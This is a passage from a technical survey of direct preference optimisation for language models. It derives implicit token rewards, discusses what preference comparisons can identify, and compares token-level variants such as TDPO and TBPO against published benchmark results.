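This inverts the soft Bellman equation. The usual calculation goes from rewards to soft values and then to a policy, whereas this formula goes from the policy and its soft values back to the reward. When we add up the token rewards of a response, the soft values of the intermediate prefixes cancel, as they did when we multiplied the token probabilities, and only that of the prompt remains:

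Σₜ r(sₜ, yₜ) = Σₜ β log( π_opt(yₜ|sₜ) / π_ref(yₜ|sₜ) ) + V(x)

We now substitute this total into the version of the Bradley–Terry model that compares sums of token rewards. Both responses start from the same prompt, so V(x) cancels. The token log ratios add up to the log ratio of the whole response, so the loss is identical to the first one. The terms that cancel are also the same in both derivations, because V(x) = β log Z(x).

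The second derivation leaves the algorithm unchanged but shows that it is correct under broader conditions. The first assumes that a judge reacts to one reward for the whole response, while the second also allows rewards at many different tokens, with DPO still targeting the optimal policy. For the soft values to cancel, both responses must start from the same prompt and run to their end, and the transitions must be deterministic.

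The implicit token reward is β log(π(u|s)/π_ref(u|s)), which Zhong and colleagues reuse as a dense reward for PPO. Whether it should be called a reward depends on what preference comparisons can determine.

### Every language model is a soft Q-function for something

Rafailov and colleagues also prove that, for a fixed reference model and β, token rewards and soft Qs correspond one to one. The backward calculation produces exactly one set of soft Qs from the rewards. To recover the rewards, we use the soft Qs to compute the soft value of every prefix, and each reward is then Q(s, u) − V(su).

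Two different rewards can't share the same soft Qs. Working back from the ends of the responses, we reach a first place where the rewards differ. All later rewards agree, so V(su) is the same for both. Each soft Q is the reward plus V(su), so the soft Qs must differ at that place. With β = 1, the map from rewards to soft Qs is the one Blondel and colleagues later used to convert response scores into logits.

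The proof requires that every response end with a soft value of zero and that the process never return to an earlier state. Text satisfies the second condition because a prefix only grows. In a maze with a loop, a state can recur, so the proof can't work backward from a final state. Earlier results of this kind for imitation learning used a discount factor below 1 instead. The correspondence would still hold with random transitions if the transition probabilities were known, because one could then subtract the average of the next soft values.

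Rafailov and colleagues conclude from this that a language model is always the optimal soft Q-function for some reward. That is correct, but it holds for every model, so we learn little from it about any particular one. Even a model that writes nonsense is optimal for a reward that favors nonsense. The connection to human preferences comes entirely from the comparisons used in training.

A policy also corresponds to more than one set of soft Qs, and therefore to more than one set of token rewards. Suppose β = 1 and we add 3 to every logit at one prefix. The next-token probabilities stay the same, but the soft Qs and the soft value at that prefix rise by 3. As a result, the recovered reward rises by 3 for every token chosen at that prefix and falls by 3 for the token that led to it.

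### What comparisons can determine

The change in the last example is a case of potential-based shaping. We choose any function Φ of the prefix and define a new reward

r′(s, u) = r(s, u) + Φ(su) − Φ(s)

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues add that, for text, shaping also leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. Their paper does not prove the converse, that two token rewards with equal totals on every complete response differ only by shaping. We need the converse to know exactly which token rewards comparisons cannot distinguish.

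The proof is short. Let d(s, u) be the difference r′(s, u) − r(s, u). Define Φ(s) as the sum of these differences over the tokens that lead from the prompt to s. Only one sequence of tokens leads to s, so this sum has a single value. Adding one more token u adds d(s, u) to the sum, so

Φ(su) − Φ(s) = d(s, u)

which is the definition of shaping. Φ is zero at the prompt because there is nothing to add up yet, and zero at every finished response because the totals are equal. Comparisons actually determine the totals only up to a constant c for each prompt. In that case we subtract c from Φ everywhere, which makes it −c at the prompt and again zero at the end.

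The definition of Φ requires each prefix to have only one history, which is a stronger condition than determinism. Chess moves are deterministic, for example, but different move orders can reach the same position, so the sum of differences might depend on the route. If both routes can continue to the same ending, equal totals imply that the two sums agree, so the result still holds with one more step in the argument.

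If a robot can return to an earlier state, judges' comparisons of equal-length clips don't determine its reward up to shaping. Adding 1 to the reward of every step leaves all those comparisons unchanged, but it isn't shaping, because shaping terms must add up to zero around a loop. In the toy case, adding 1 to the reward of every token is shaping, because the number of tokens so far can be read from the prefix.

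Shaping lowers both V(s) and Q(s, u) by Φ(s), so their difference, the soft advantage, does not change. Enough comparisons between enough responses therefore determine the soft advantage of every token that the reference model can produce, but not a "true" token reward. The table shows the implicit token reward alongside the two ways of dividing the toy rewards from the first section. All three predict the same comparisons.

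| Token | All reward on the last token | Part of the reward moved to an opening b | Implicit token reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a at the start | 0 | 0 | −0.288 |
| b at the start | 0 | 1.386 | 0.223 |
| a after a | 0 | 0 | −0.405 |
| b after a | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.288 |
| a after b | 0 | −1.386 | −0.916 |
| b after b | 2.773 | 1.386 | 1.856 |

For the response bb, the implicit token rewards 0.223 and 1.856 add up to 2.079, which is ln 16 − ln 2. Each total in the last column is lower than the matching totals in the other two columns by ln 2, the soft value of the prompt.

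The last column shows the only member of the family for which every prefix has a soft value of zero. Each token in it already receives credit for all the future reward it makes possible. An opening b therefore gets a positive number even in the response ba, which earns nothing, and the following a gets a negative number because it rules out the reward that b made possible.

The split also depends on the reference model. Suppose the judges' preferences stay the same, but after an opening b the reference model gives each token a probability of 0.5. The implicit rewards of bb become 0.531 and 0.633. The second b's share of the credit falls from 89% to 54% because it is no longer rare under the reference model. A token gets a large implicit reward when training has to change its probability a lot, and the size of that change depends partly on the probability the reference model gave it.

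For the same reason, a negative value doesn't mean that a token is bad. Rafailov and colleagues note that the average implicit reward over the reference model's own choices is −β · KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is negative whenever the policies differ. In the toy case it is −0.381 for whole responses. They use this to explain why preferred responses often become less probable during DPO training. Developers commonly fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses first, which makes those responses resemble the model's own samples, whose implicit rewards must fall on average. In their experiment, when this fine-tuning came first, both preferred and rejected responses lost probability during DPO, while the gap between them grew. Without it, the implicit rewards of preferred responses stayed above zero.

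The constant for each prompt can matter outside DPO. Cen and colleagues add a term to the loss that favours or discourages rewards with a high soft value at the prompt. That value depends on the constant, which comparisons don't determine, so they first had to set it by requiring the average reward to be zero under a chosen distribution of responses.

### A few comparisons leave the split to generalisation

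Real data cover a tiny fraction of possible responses, and DPO's loss for each comparison depends only on each response's sum of token log ratios. (Token-level variants such as TDPO and TBPO change the loss.) Suppose judges in the toy case compare only bb with ab and pick bb eight times in nine. The policy then fits the data perfectly if the log ratio of bb exceeds that of ab by ln 8.

One policy achieves this by changing only the first token's probabilities, giving b a probability of 8/9. Another changes only the second token's probabilities after b, giving b a probability of 0.8. The two policies have the same loss, but the first assigns the credit in bb to the first b and writes ba 80% of the time, while the second assigns it to the second b and writes ba 10% of the time. Their average rewards are 0.28 and 1.28, compared with 0.31 for the reference model, so a policy can match every observed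 comparison and still be worse than the model it started from.

The solution that training finds depends on how the network generalises. A comparison between ba and aa would expose the first policy's mistake, as would the outcomes for similar prompts. Rafailov and colleagues therefore say that the training data determine how close the learned advantage is to the true one.

The difficulty is greatest for prefixes. For an optimal policy, the implicit token rewards summed over a prefix equal the rewards earned so far plus the soft value of the prefix, minus the soft value of the prompt. In the toy case, the opening b scores 0.223 and the opening a scores −0.288, which correctly ranks their prospects. But *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that comparisons of complete responses don't directly train a model to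 rank prefixes.

They prove that comparing prefixes of equal length would lead to the same optimal policy if each prefix's score includes the soft value it has reached. Nobody has such labels, so their method cuts the longer response to the length of the shorter one and keeps the original label. To check the labels, they generated new endings for the cut responses and scored them with a reward model. The ranking stayed the same in 91% to 98% of cases, depending on the data.

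For a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, training DPO on the cut pairs raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark with an automatic judge, from 12.9% to 24.7%. This suggests that ordinary DPO had learned the early tokens poorly. But cutting also removes length as a clue to which response won, which might explain some of the gain. On one already instruction-tuned Llama model, the length-adjusted rate rose from 65.9% to 70.4%, but the unadjusted rate fell from 63.3% to 58.2%.

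### Coloured tokens and beam search

Rafailov and colleagues looked for credit assignment in a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model they had trained with DPO on TL;DR, a data set of Reddit post summaries. In one post, a job applicant had asked for a salary of 38,000 to 45,000 dollars and received an offer of 38,000 for an entry-level position. The researchers introduced two errors into a correct summary of the post, an offer of 250,000 and a management position, and then coloured every token by its implicit reward.

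The colours highlighted the wrong salary and the wrong position and changed little elsewhere, even though the model had received no labels for individual tokens. We should expect this pattern from a soft advantage. The false salary makes a good summary less likely as soon as it appears. Later tokens are judged relative to a prefix that already contains the error, so correct ones need not score lower, and a second error can still stand out.

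The evidence is qualitative, and Rafailov and colleagues call for larger studies. They show three examples. The other two involve an invented knee injury and a wrongly mentioned iPhone. Nobody counted how often the colours were right across the test set, or checked whether the colours would also highlight a surprising phrase that was true.

A second experiment used the soft values for search. For the optimal policy, the inverted equation gives

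Σₜ ( r(sₜ, yₜ) + β log π_ref(yₜ|sₜ) ) + V(s) = V(x) + Σₜ β log π_opt(yₜ|sₜ)

where the sums run over the tokens of a partial response ending at s. The left side is what a search guided by a reward model and a value function would maximise. On the right, V(x) is fixed by the prompt, so looking for the most probable text under the policy amounts to the same search, without a separate value network. In the toy case both sides equal −0.22 for bb, which is the best response by either measure.

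The team tested this with beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial responses and extends each by one token at a time. They generated summaries for 256 held-out posts, using models trained with three values of β, and had GPT-4 compare each summary with the one people had preferred. Five beams raised win rates by 10–15% over a single beam. With more beams, win rates fell and the summaries became extremely long.

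The improvement fits the theory, but a better search for probable text might also help a language model that wasn't trained on comparisons. Running the same search on the reference model would separate the two explanations. If the model's probabilities came from the true soft Qs, a wider search would find text that scored higher on the true objective, so the decline suggests that they don't. Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to over-optimisation, in which the search finds text whose learned reward is too high. If they are right, the implicit rewards are useful for text close to what the model usually writes but misleading for text further from it.

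### Line breaks, and what counts as a key token

*Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a later, less encouraging example, a school mathematics problem in which DPO's largest implicit rewards fall on line breaks in both the correct and the incorrect answer. DPO gives important numbers, such as an incorrect figure of 135 dollars, almost no reward or penalty. The paper's own model, Q-RM, learns token scores in a network that doesn't have to generate text, and it penalises wrong numbers in the same example.

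The DPO loss helps explain why line breaks can keep a reward bonus. If two responses contain the same number of line breaks, any bonus that every line break receives cancels in the comparison, so the loss on such pairs doesn't penalize the bonus. Chen and colleagues instead attribute the bonus to the link between reward and generation, since a confident model can be wrong. But the implicit reward measures a change from the reference model, so a mistake that the trained and reference models make with equal confidence gets a reward of zero.

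The example is also an indirect test, because a soft advantage belongs to the token that changes how well the answer is likely to turn out, which may come before the visible mistake. If a solution goes wrong at the choice of method, the wrong number that follows may already be expected. Comparing the colours with the tokens a person finds important therefore tests for something slightly different. The same is true of the Reddit summaries, where the colours happened to match.

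Chen and colleagues' stronger result comes from grade-school problems, where DPO's score for the whole response identified the correct answer more often than Q-RM's did. Even so, reinforcement learning produced weaker policies with DPO's token rewards than with Q-RM's. As the identifiability argument predicts, accurate scores for whole responses did not guarantee a useful division of the score among tokens. Comparisons don't identify the correct division for Q-RM either, so its success is evidence that it generalises better, not that it learned a true token reward.

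*Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that DPO's token preferences are imprecise, based on a colour-coded pair of responses. Its numerical comparison is of whole responses. The average gap between the implicit rewards of preferred and rejected responses was 0.54 for DPO and 0.74 for a variant called DPO-BMC. This is weak evidence about individual tokens, because a wider gap may reflect only a larger change in the policy.

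### Does more training fix the token rewards?

Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Se-DPO*, suggest that the noise Chen and colleagues saw belongs to an early stage of training. They tracked implicit token rewards through a DPO run and found that the tokens with the largest values changed considerably between early and late training. In a separate run of their own method, which learns a weight for each token, the top 20% of tokens early in training and the top 20% at the end overlapped by 33.6%, compared with about 20% expected by chance.

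This shows that the ranking changes during training, so token rewards from an early checkpoint will probably rank tokens differently from later ones. Zhao and colleagues measure each checkpoint's agreement with the last one, which must reach 100% at the end whatever the model has learned. They don't compare the final values with independent labels of errors, so the result doesn't show that the final ranking is right.

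Their measurement of noise is more useful. They recorded how much each token's implicit reward varied over the second half of training, and found that this had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the entropy of the reference model's next-token distribution. Where the reference model has many plausible continuations, small changes in the policy produce large swings in the log ratio, so a bright colour on a token there may mean only that many wordings were plausible.

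Zhao and colleagues concede that shaping makes token rewards non-unique, and adopt the DPO log ratio as a convention. This is reasonable because the log ratio corresponds to the soft advantage, which shaping can't change. *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) makes the stronger claim that DPO yields an optimal estimate of a token-level reward. Its proof adds up the token rewards, cancels the soft values between prefixes, and then takes each remaining log ratio as the reward of its token. Equal totals don't justify that last step, because the token rewards in every other column of the table above add up to the same total.

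The log ratios can still be useful for choosing tokens. Yang and colleagues trained a small model with DPO, used it to select the 30% of tokens with the most extreme scores, and trained larger models on those alone. This worked better than competing methods. Se-DPO, which updates its weights during training, raised a Llama model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 40.8% to 50.6%, while fixed weights reached only 41.2%. But the model's score on MT-Bench, another chat benchmark, fell from 8.2 to 6.9. These results suggest that the implicit rewards are a rough guide to where training should concentrate, but don't establish that they measure each token's contribution.

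### Why the totals can fail too

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, tested the scores of complete responses. They trained two kinds of reward model from the same language models, using the same comparisons and loss. The explicit kind computes a score from the network's internal representation of the finished response, while the implicit kind uses DPO's log ratio. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each kind ranked correctly, averaged over six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

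| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New chat responses | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| Chat | Paraphrased or translated chat responses | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics | New responses from the same source | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another source | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

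The implicit models do worst when the meaning is familiar but the wording is new. In a smaller experiment, Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of model to prefer statements of agreement over statements of disagreement, using four fixed wordings of each. Both kinds ranked the original wordings perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still perfect, while the implicit ones were right about 2% of the time, far below chance.

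Razin and colleagues attribute this to competition between tokens. Raising the probability of "yes" after a given prefix takes probability from the other tokens, including other ways of agreeing. A paraphrase of the preferred answer can therefore lose reward when the preferred answer gains it. An explicit reward model has no such competition, and its internal representations of two wordings tend to be similar if their meanings are. Razin and colleagues derive this effect with the internal representations held fixed, but they trained the whole network in their experiments.

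They also rule out a popular alternative explanation, that an implicit reward model must learn to generate good answers before it can recognise them. They trained one to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit every point once and return to the start. It ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly but generated no correct routes. This is possible because the implicit reward depends on the log ratio of two probabilities, which can be large even when both are tiny.

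These results are consistent with the theorem that implicit rewards can represent any Bradley–Terry preferences, since the failure is in training, which doesn't find the correct rewards. Although the tests scored only complete responses, they also show that some individual tokens have the wrong values. Correct soft advantages add up to the correct total reward minus a constant for the prompt, so if two responses to the same prompt are ranked in the wrong order, at least one token in them has the wrong value. But implicit models did better in mathematics and code after chat training, so we can't simply call them worse.

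The later tests don't contradict the mathematical claims of Rafailov and colleagues, because those claims describe an optimal policy and none of the tested models is optimal. DPO can in principle learn the optimal policy for any token reward, and that policy's log ratios are soft advantages. Rafailov and colleagues also claim that training on ordinary comparisons gives individual tokens the right credit, but their evidence is a handful of examples with coloured tokens. The later tests give reasons to doubt this claim when the wording is unfamiliar or the reference model is uncertain.

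## Where do token-level variants of DPO part from DPO?

In DPO, the way credit is divided among tokens depends on how the model generalises, and several later methods are designed to control this division. They still learn from pairs of whole responses, but they change the formula that connects token probabilities to preferences. The best known of them, TDPO, can fit every preference that DPO fits and still produce a different policy. In TDPO, a token's value depends on what the reference model would write next, while at DPO's optimum it depends on what the optimal policy would write next.

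### An objective for each prefix

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, start from a single prefix s. They define the reference Q of a token, Q_ref(s, u), as the expected future reward if u comes next and the reference model writes the rest of the response. V_ref(s) is the average of Q_ref over the reference model's own choices, and the reference advantage A_ref(s, u) is Q_ref(s, u) − V_ref(s). TDPO's objective is to choose the next-token probabilities that maximise

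E[ A_ref(s, u) ] − β · KL( π(·|s) ‖ π_ref(·|s) )

where the average is over tokens drawn from π. The prefixes come from the data set, so the objective ignores the effect of the policy's earlier choices on which prefixes it reaches.

The idea comes from trust region policy optimisation, an older algorithm that improves a policy in limited steps. If the new policy's choices have a non-negative average reference advantage at every prefix, then the new policy earns at least as much reward as the reference model. The solution is

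π(u|s) = π_ref(u|s) · exp( Q_ref(s, u) / β ) / Z(s)

where Z(s) makes the probabilities sum to 1. This has the same form as the KL-regularised optimum, with the reference Q in place of the soft Q.

### From advantages to a loss

Nobody knows Q_ref or Z(s) for a real model, so Zeng and colleagues do what the inventors of DPO did and eliminate the unknowns. They begin by rewriting the Bradley–Terry model. Appending a token leads to only one prefix, so Q_ref(s, u) equals r(s, u) + V_ref(su), and each advantage is r(s, u) + V_ref(su) − V_ref(s). When we add the advantages along a response, the intermediate values cancel:

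Σₜ A_ref(sₜ, yₜ) = r(x, y) − V_ref(x)

Two responses to the same prompt share V_ref(x), so the difference between their summed advantages equals the difference between their rewards. With random transitions, the intermediate values would not cancel.

The next step solves TDPO's optimal policy for Q_ref, which gives β log(π(u|s)/π_ref(u|s)) + β log Z(s). Subtracting the average over the reference model's choices removes log Z(s), because it is the same for every token at that prefix. What remains is

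A_ref(s, u) = β log( π(u|s) / π_ref(u|s) ) + β · KL( π_ref(·|s) ‖ π(·|s) )

The divergence here has the reference model first, an order called forward KL. Its sum over the prefixes of one response is the sequential KL:

SeqKL(y) = Σₜ KL( π_ref(·|sₜ) ‖ π(·|sₜ) )

TDPO's original loss, TDPO₁, is the negative logarithm of σ(m), where y is the preferred response, y′ is the other one, and

m = β log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) − β log( π(y′|x)/π_ref(y′|x) ) + β · SeqKL(y) − β · SeqKL(y′)

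The first two terms are DPO's. The other two need no sampling, only the full next-token distributions of both models along the two responses.

TDPO's extra terms are easier to understand as a change of baseline than as a constraint on divergence, which is how Zeng and colleagues describe them. DPO's implicit token reward is negative on average over tokens drawn from the reference model, and TDPO's KL term raises that average to zero, as a reference advantage requires. The log ratio therefore serves as a soft advantage in DPO, while the log ratio plus the KL term serves as a reference advantage in TDPO.

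### The same odds from two policies

In the toy case with β = 1, an opening a has a reference Q of 0.5 · ln 2, or 0.347, and a soft Q of 0.405. An opening b has a reference Q of 0.1 · ln 16, or 0.277, and a soft Q of 0.916. The opening b has the higher soft Q but the lower reference Q, because the reference model rarely follows it with the second b that earns the high reward. At the second token, the reference Q and soft Q are equal because no tokens follow.

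| | DPO's target | TDPO's target |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of an opening b | 0.625 | 0.483 |
| Probability of b after b | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Probability of bb | 0.40 | 0.309 |
| Average reward | 1.28 | 1.10 |
| Divergence from the reference model | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Reward minus divergence | 0.69 | 0.65 |

Both policies reproduce the judges' odds exactly. DPO's policy has log ratios of ln 8 for bb and −ln 2 for aa, which differ by ln 16. For TDPO's policy, the log ratio plus sequential KL is 1.821 + 0.640 for bb and −0.371 + 0.060 for aa, which also differ by ln 16. The two losses therefore produce different policies from the same preferences, and no amount of preference data could show that one loss fits better.

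TDPO's target is one step of improvement on the reference model. A second step would recompute the value of each token under the improved policy, include the later KL penalties, and keep the original reference model in the penalty. In the toy case, the second step would reach DPO's target, because the first step already gives the second tokens the correct probabilities.

The KL-regularised optimum earns, by definition, the most reward possible at its own divergence. TDPO's target earns 1.10 at a divergence of 0.44, where the best policy would earn 1.13, so its lower reward is only partly due to staying closer to the reference policy. TDPO's target falls further behind DPO's as β shrinks. At β = 0.1, a common setting for DPO, TDPO's target opens with b only a third of the time and earns 1.39 on average, while DPO's target nearly always writes bb and earns 2.77. As β approaches zero, TDPO's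 target never opens with b.

### What the reference Q misses

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, prove the same kind of failure for methods that steer a frozen reference model with its own Q during generation. In their example, the left branch of a tree always gives a reward of 0.1. On the right branch, the reference model picks a reward of 1 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise. The reference Qs are therefore 0.1 and 0.05, so as β approaches zero the steered model always goes left and gets 0.1. The soft Q of the right branch is β log(0.05 · exp(1/β) + 0.95), which is 0.70 at β = 0.1. As β approaches zero, the optimal policy goes right and gets 1.

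They add that the reference Q can also lead to a larger divergence, but they count only the divergence from the choice of branch. To collect the reward of 1, the optimal policy must also raise the probability of the second choice from 0.05 to 1, which adds ln 20 to its divergence. Steering by the reference Q therefore leads to the larger divergence only if the reference model takes the left branch less than a twentieth as often as the right.

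Zhou and colleagues' own method, Q♯, estimates the soft Q directly. For text, the reference Q is the average reward of the reference model's completions, while the soft Q is calculated from the average exponential of those rewards. A small network can learn the distribution of the rewards by supervised learning, and either Q can be calculated from that distribution. Zhou and colleagues trained a network with 1 billion parameters and used it to steer models with 8 billion. The baseline, controlled decoding, steers by the reference Q.

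| Model and problems | Accuracy, no steering | Accuracy, reference Q | Accuracy, soft Q | Divergence, reference Q | Divergence, soft Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, grade school | 69.1 | 77.8 | 78.4 | 6.39 | 2.65 |
| Llama 3, competition | 25.4 | 24.9 | 27.1 | 15.27 | 7.14 |
| Llama 3.1, grade school | 82.9 | 84.5 | 85.1 | 7.43 | 3.67 |
| Llama 3.1, competition | 43.9 | 45.3 | 46.7 | 26.8 | 8.69 |

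The accuracy gaps are weak evidence about the two Qs, because controlled decoding in its original form also uses a fixed data set and a squared-error loss. In the ablations for Q♯, squared error lowered accuracy by 0.9 to 2 points, and a single round of data collection lowered it by about 1 point. Together, these two effects could explain the whole gap.

The difference in divergence is harder to explain away, and the formulas predict it. When an answer is either right or wrong, both Qs depend only on p, the probability that the reference model will succeed after a given token. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy favours a token with p = 0.9 over one with p = 0.5 by a factor of 1.8, while a policy that uses the reference Q favours it by a factor of 55. For a token with p = 0.05 over one with p = 0.01, the factors are 5 and 1.5 respectively. Using the reference Q therefore exaggerates differences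 among promising tokens and understates them among unpromising ones.

In some tasks the choice of Q makes little difference. Zhou and colleagues also tested path-finding on a star-shaped graph, where the reference model picks the first step at random and follows that path to its end. Steering with either Q nearly solved the task. The reference model finishes correctly whenever the first step is right, so the two Qs rank the first steps in the same order.

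### TDPO's second loss

Zeng and colleagues noticed that TDPO₁ tends to increase the sequential KL of the preferred response, because a larger value raises m. To prevent this, TDPO₂ multiplies both sequential KL terms by a constant α and treats the preferred response's term as a fixed number when computing the gradient. Training can then still reduce the divergence along rejected responses, but the loss no longer favors increasing it along preferred ones.

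The constant α moves the target between DPO's and TDPO₁'s. If we ignore the blocked gradient, the policy that fits all the toy preferences opens with b with probability 0.625 at α = 0, 0.555 at α = 0.5 and 0.483 at α = 1. When a policy matches the judges' odds exactly, the gradients from pairs labelled one way normally cancel those from pairs labelled the other way. In TDPO₂, the blocked gradient leaves a remainder that lowers the forward KL along both responses. TDPO₂ therefore pulls the policy towards the reference model and does not match the judges' odds even with unlimited data.

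Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on film reviews and plotted average reward, a classifier's score of how positive the generated text was, against divergence. Both versions of TDPO reached a higher reward than DPO at the same divergence. That advantage can't come from the target, because no policy can get a higher reward than the KL-regularised optimum with the same divergence. It must come from how training with limited data approaches the target, for instance from better control over rejected responses, on which the sequential KL grew fastest under DPO. Values of α above 1 made the reward harder to raise, and Zeng and colleagues settled on 0.5.

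They also trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues. TDPO₂ scored 67.3% on their measure of agreement with the preferred responses, compared with 60.1% for TDPO₁ and 59.4% for DPO. The entropy of its outputs, a measure of diversity, was 4.9, compared with 4.7 for TDPO₁ and 3.2 for DPO. The extra terms seem to preserve variety, which is plausible because forward KL is large when a policy gives very low probability to tokens that are likely under the reference model.

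Other teams have not found a consistent quality advantage for TDPO. *2D-DPO* (Li, He and colleagues, 2024), *TIS-DPO* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) and *TokenRatio* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) propose rival methods and include TDPO as a baseline.

| Comparison | Model | DPO | TDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, win rate on Arena-Hard | Qwen2 7B | 29.4 | 25.9 |
| Same | Llama 3 8B | 25.9 | 23.4 |
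| Liu and colleagues, percentage of safe responses | Llama 2 7B | 74.4 | 75.9 |
| Same | Mistral 7B | 81.2 | 82.3 |
| Nguyen and colleagues, average of six benchmarks | Mistral 7B | 59.3 | 58.4 |
| Same | Llama 3 8B | 66.2 | 67.9 |

TDPO wins three comparisons and loses three. The Arena-Hard scores have 95% confidence intervals of about ±2 points, and researchers proposing a rival method may tune TDPO less carefully than its inventors did. Still, the table gives little reason to expect TDPO to improve answers in general.

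### A preference at every position

Nguyen and colleagues object that TDPO still assumes a comparison between whole responses and merely redistributes it over the tokens. Their method, token-level Bregman preference optimisation (TBPO), changes the preference model itself. It assumes a separate comparison at each position t:

P(yₜ preferred to y′ₜ) = σ( S(sₜ, yₜ) − S(s′ₜ, y′ₜ) )

The score S is the reference model's Q-value in TBPO-Q and its advantage in TBPO-A. Both versions have the same target policy as TDPO, the one-step improvement on the reference model.

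After the first token, the two responses usually have different prefixes, so quantities that depend only on the prefix no longer cancel. TBPO corrects for this with a state weight wₜ, and the margin at position t is

mₜ = β log( π(yₜ|sₜ)/π_ref(yₜ|sₜ) ) − β log( π(y′ₜ|s′ₜ)/π_ref(y′ₜ|s′ₜ) ) − β log wₜ

In TBPO-Q, wₜ is Z(s′ₜ)/Z(sₜ). In TBPO-A, log wₜ is the forward KL at the losing prefix minus the forward KL at the winning one. If bb beats aa in the toy case, the weight at the second token is 1.5/2.5 = 0.6 in TBPO-Q and 0.56 in TBPO-A. Calculating Z for a real language model takes too much computation, so TBPO-Q trains a small network to predict log Z from the model's last hidden layer. TBPO-A estimates the KL terms from the probabilities of sampled tokens.

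The loss is an average over positions up to the end of the shorter response. Nguyen and colleagues derive a family of such losses from Bregman divergences, which measure the error of one ratio as an estimate of another. All of them have the same minimum if the preference model is right. With the setting used in the experiments, the loss at each position is (exp(−mₜ) − mₜ − 1)/4. When the margin is already large, this loss keeps falling at a nearly constant rate as the margin grows, while DPO's logistic loss levels off.

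### Does one label hold for every token?

TBPO applies the preference label for the whole pair at each position. Nguyen and colleagues reply that the labels are more than copies of that preference because the method compares progressively longer prefixes. They call the method a surrogate derived from whole-response preferences. In the loss, however, the same response counts as the winner at every position.

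We can test this on the first token of the toy case. Suppose the reference model completes one response that starts with b and another that starts with a, and a judge compares them. With probability 0.1 the b response is bb, which beats aa with probability 0.941 and ab with probability 0.889. Otherwise it is ba, which beats aa with probability 0.5 and ab with probability 0.333. Overall, the b response wins with probability 0.467. TBPO's token model puts this probability at σ(0.277 − 0.347), or 0.483.

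The mismatch is small here because little reward is at stake. Labels record how often a response wins, whereas the reference Q measures how much reward it earns. If we raise the reward of bb to 100, the reference Q of an opening b becomes 10, and the token model predicts that b will win more than 99.9% of the time. The labels favour b only 47.5% of the time, because bb is still rare and counts as only one win per comparison, however large its reward. A policy trained on these labels would miss most of the value of the opening b.

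The labels also depend on which policy generated the responses. If the optimal policy generates the continuations, responses that open with b win with probability 0.72 instead of 0.467. Preference data often contain text from other models. The average label at an early token then reflects how those models continue the response, which the reference Q does not describe.

TBPO's derivation also sets the probability that a whole response wins equal to the product of its win probabilities at each position. For bb against aa, TBPO-Q's product is 0.483 · 0.941 = 0.454, and for aa against bb it is 0.517 · 0.059 = 0.030. The two should add up to 1, but they add up to 0.484. Each product is the probability that one response wins at both positions, which is different from the probability that a judge prefers that response.

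The choice of score matters more than the two versions' similar results suggest. When all the reward is on the last token, TBPO-Q matches the labels exactly at that token. But it compares values at different prefixes, so its predictions depend on how the total reward is divided among tokens, which is arbitrary. If an opening b and a second b each earn ln 4, the probability it gives that b after b beats a after a falls from 0.941 to 0.8. TBPO-A avoids this problem because shaping leaves the advantage unchanged. For responses of equal length, its margins also add up to the true difference in reward. At the last token, though, it gives 0.945 instead of the labels' 0.941.

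### TBPO on benchmarks

Despite these problems, TBPO did well in tests. Nguyen and colleagues trained a Mistral 7B and a Llama 3 8B model on UltraFeedback preference data and averaged their scores on six benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge, truthfulness and mathematics. BPO is a whole-response method that uses the same family of loss functions as TBPO. The last column gives training times on four H100 GPUs.

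| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 55.6 | 63.8 | not reported |
| DPO | 59.3 | 66.2 | 1 h 52 min |
| BPO | 58.3 | 65.7 | not reported |
| TDPO | 58.4 | 67.9 | 2 h 29 min |
| TIS-DPO | 59.7 | 66.8 | 5 h 40 min |
| TBPO-Q | 61.0 | 70.4 | 2 h 52 min |
| TBPO-A | 60.7 | 70.5 | 2 h 38 min |

Much of the gain is in mathematics. On grade-school problems, TBPO-Q scored 39.3 with Mistral and 78.9 with Llama, while DPO scored 34.9 and 74.2. BPO did worse than DPO on both models, so the unusual loss function alone probably doesn't explain TBPO's lead.

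An ablation on the Llama model fixed the state weight wₜ at 1, which turns each position's score into DPO's implicit token reward. This variant therefore uses the terms of DPO's margin but classifies each position separately. It averaged 68.4, which is 2.1 points higher than DPO. Restoring the state weight added another 2 points.

The first of these gains may come from truncating responses rather than from better preferences for individual tokens. TBPO ignores everything after the end of the shorter response, and the same truncation helped ordinary DPO in the experiments by Xiao and colleagues, perhaps by hiding which response was longer. TBPO's models produced shorter answers than the models they were compared with and still won more comparisons in dialogue and summarisation, as we would expect if truncation mattered. Running DPO and TBPO on the same truncated pairs would show how much the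 per-position model adds.

Nguyen and colleagues also swapped the labels of 10% of the training pairs. The Llama averages fell by about three points to 67.5 and 67.6, still above the average for DPO trained on clean labels. The preference model may provide a useful training signal even if it is wrong in detail, because in most pairs the better response probably contains better tokens on average.

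### Weights that depend on the label

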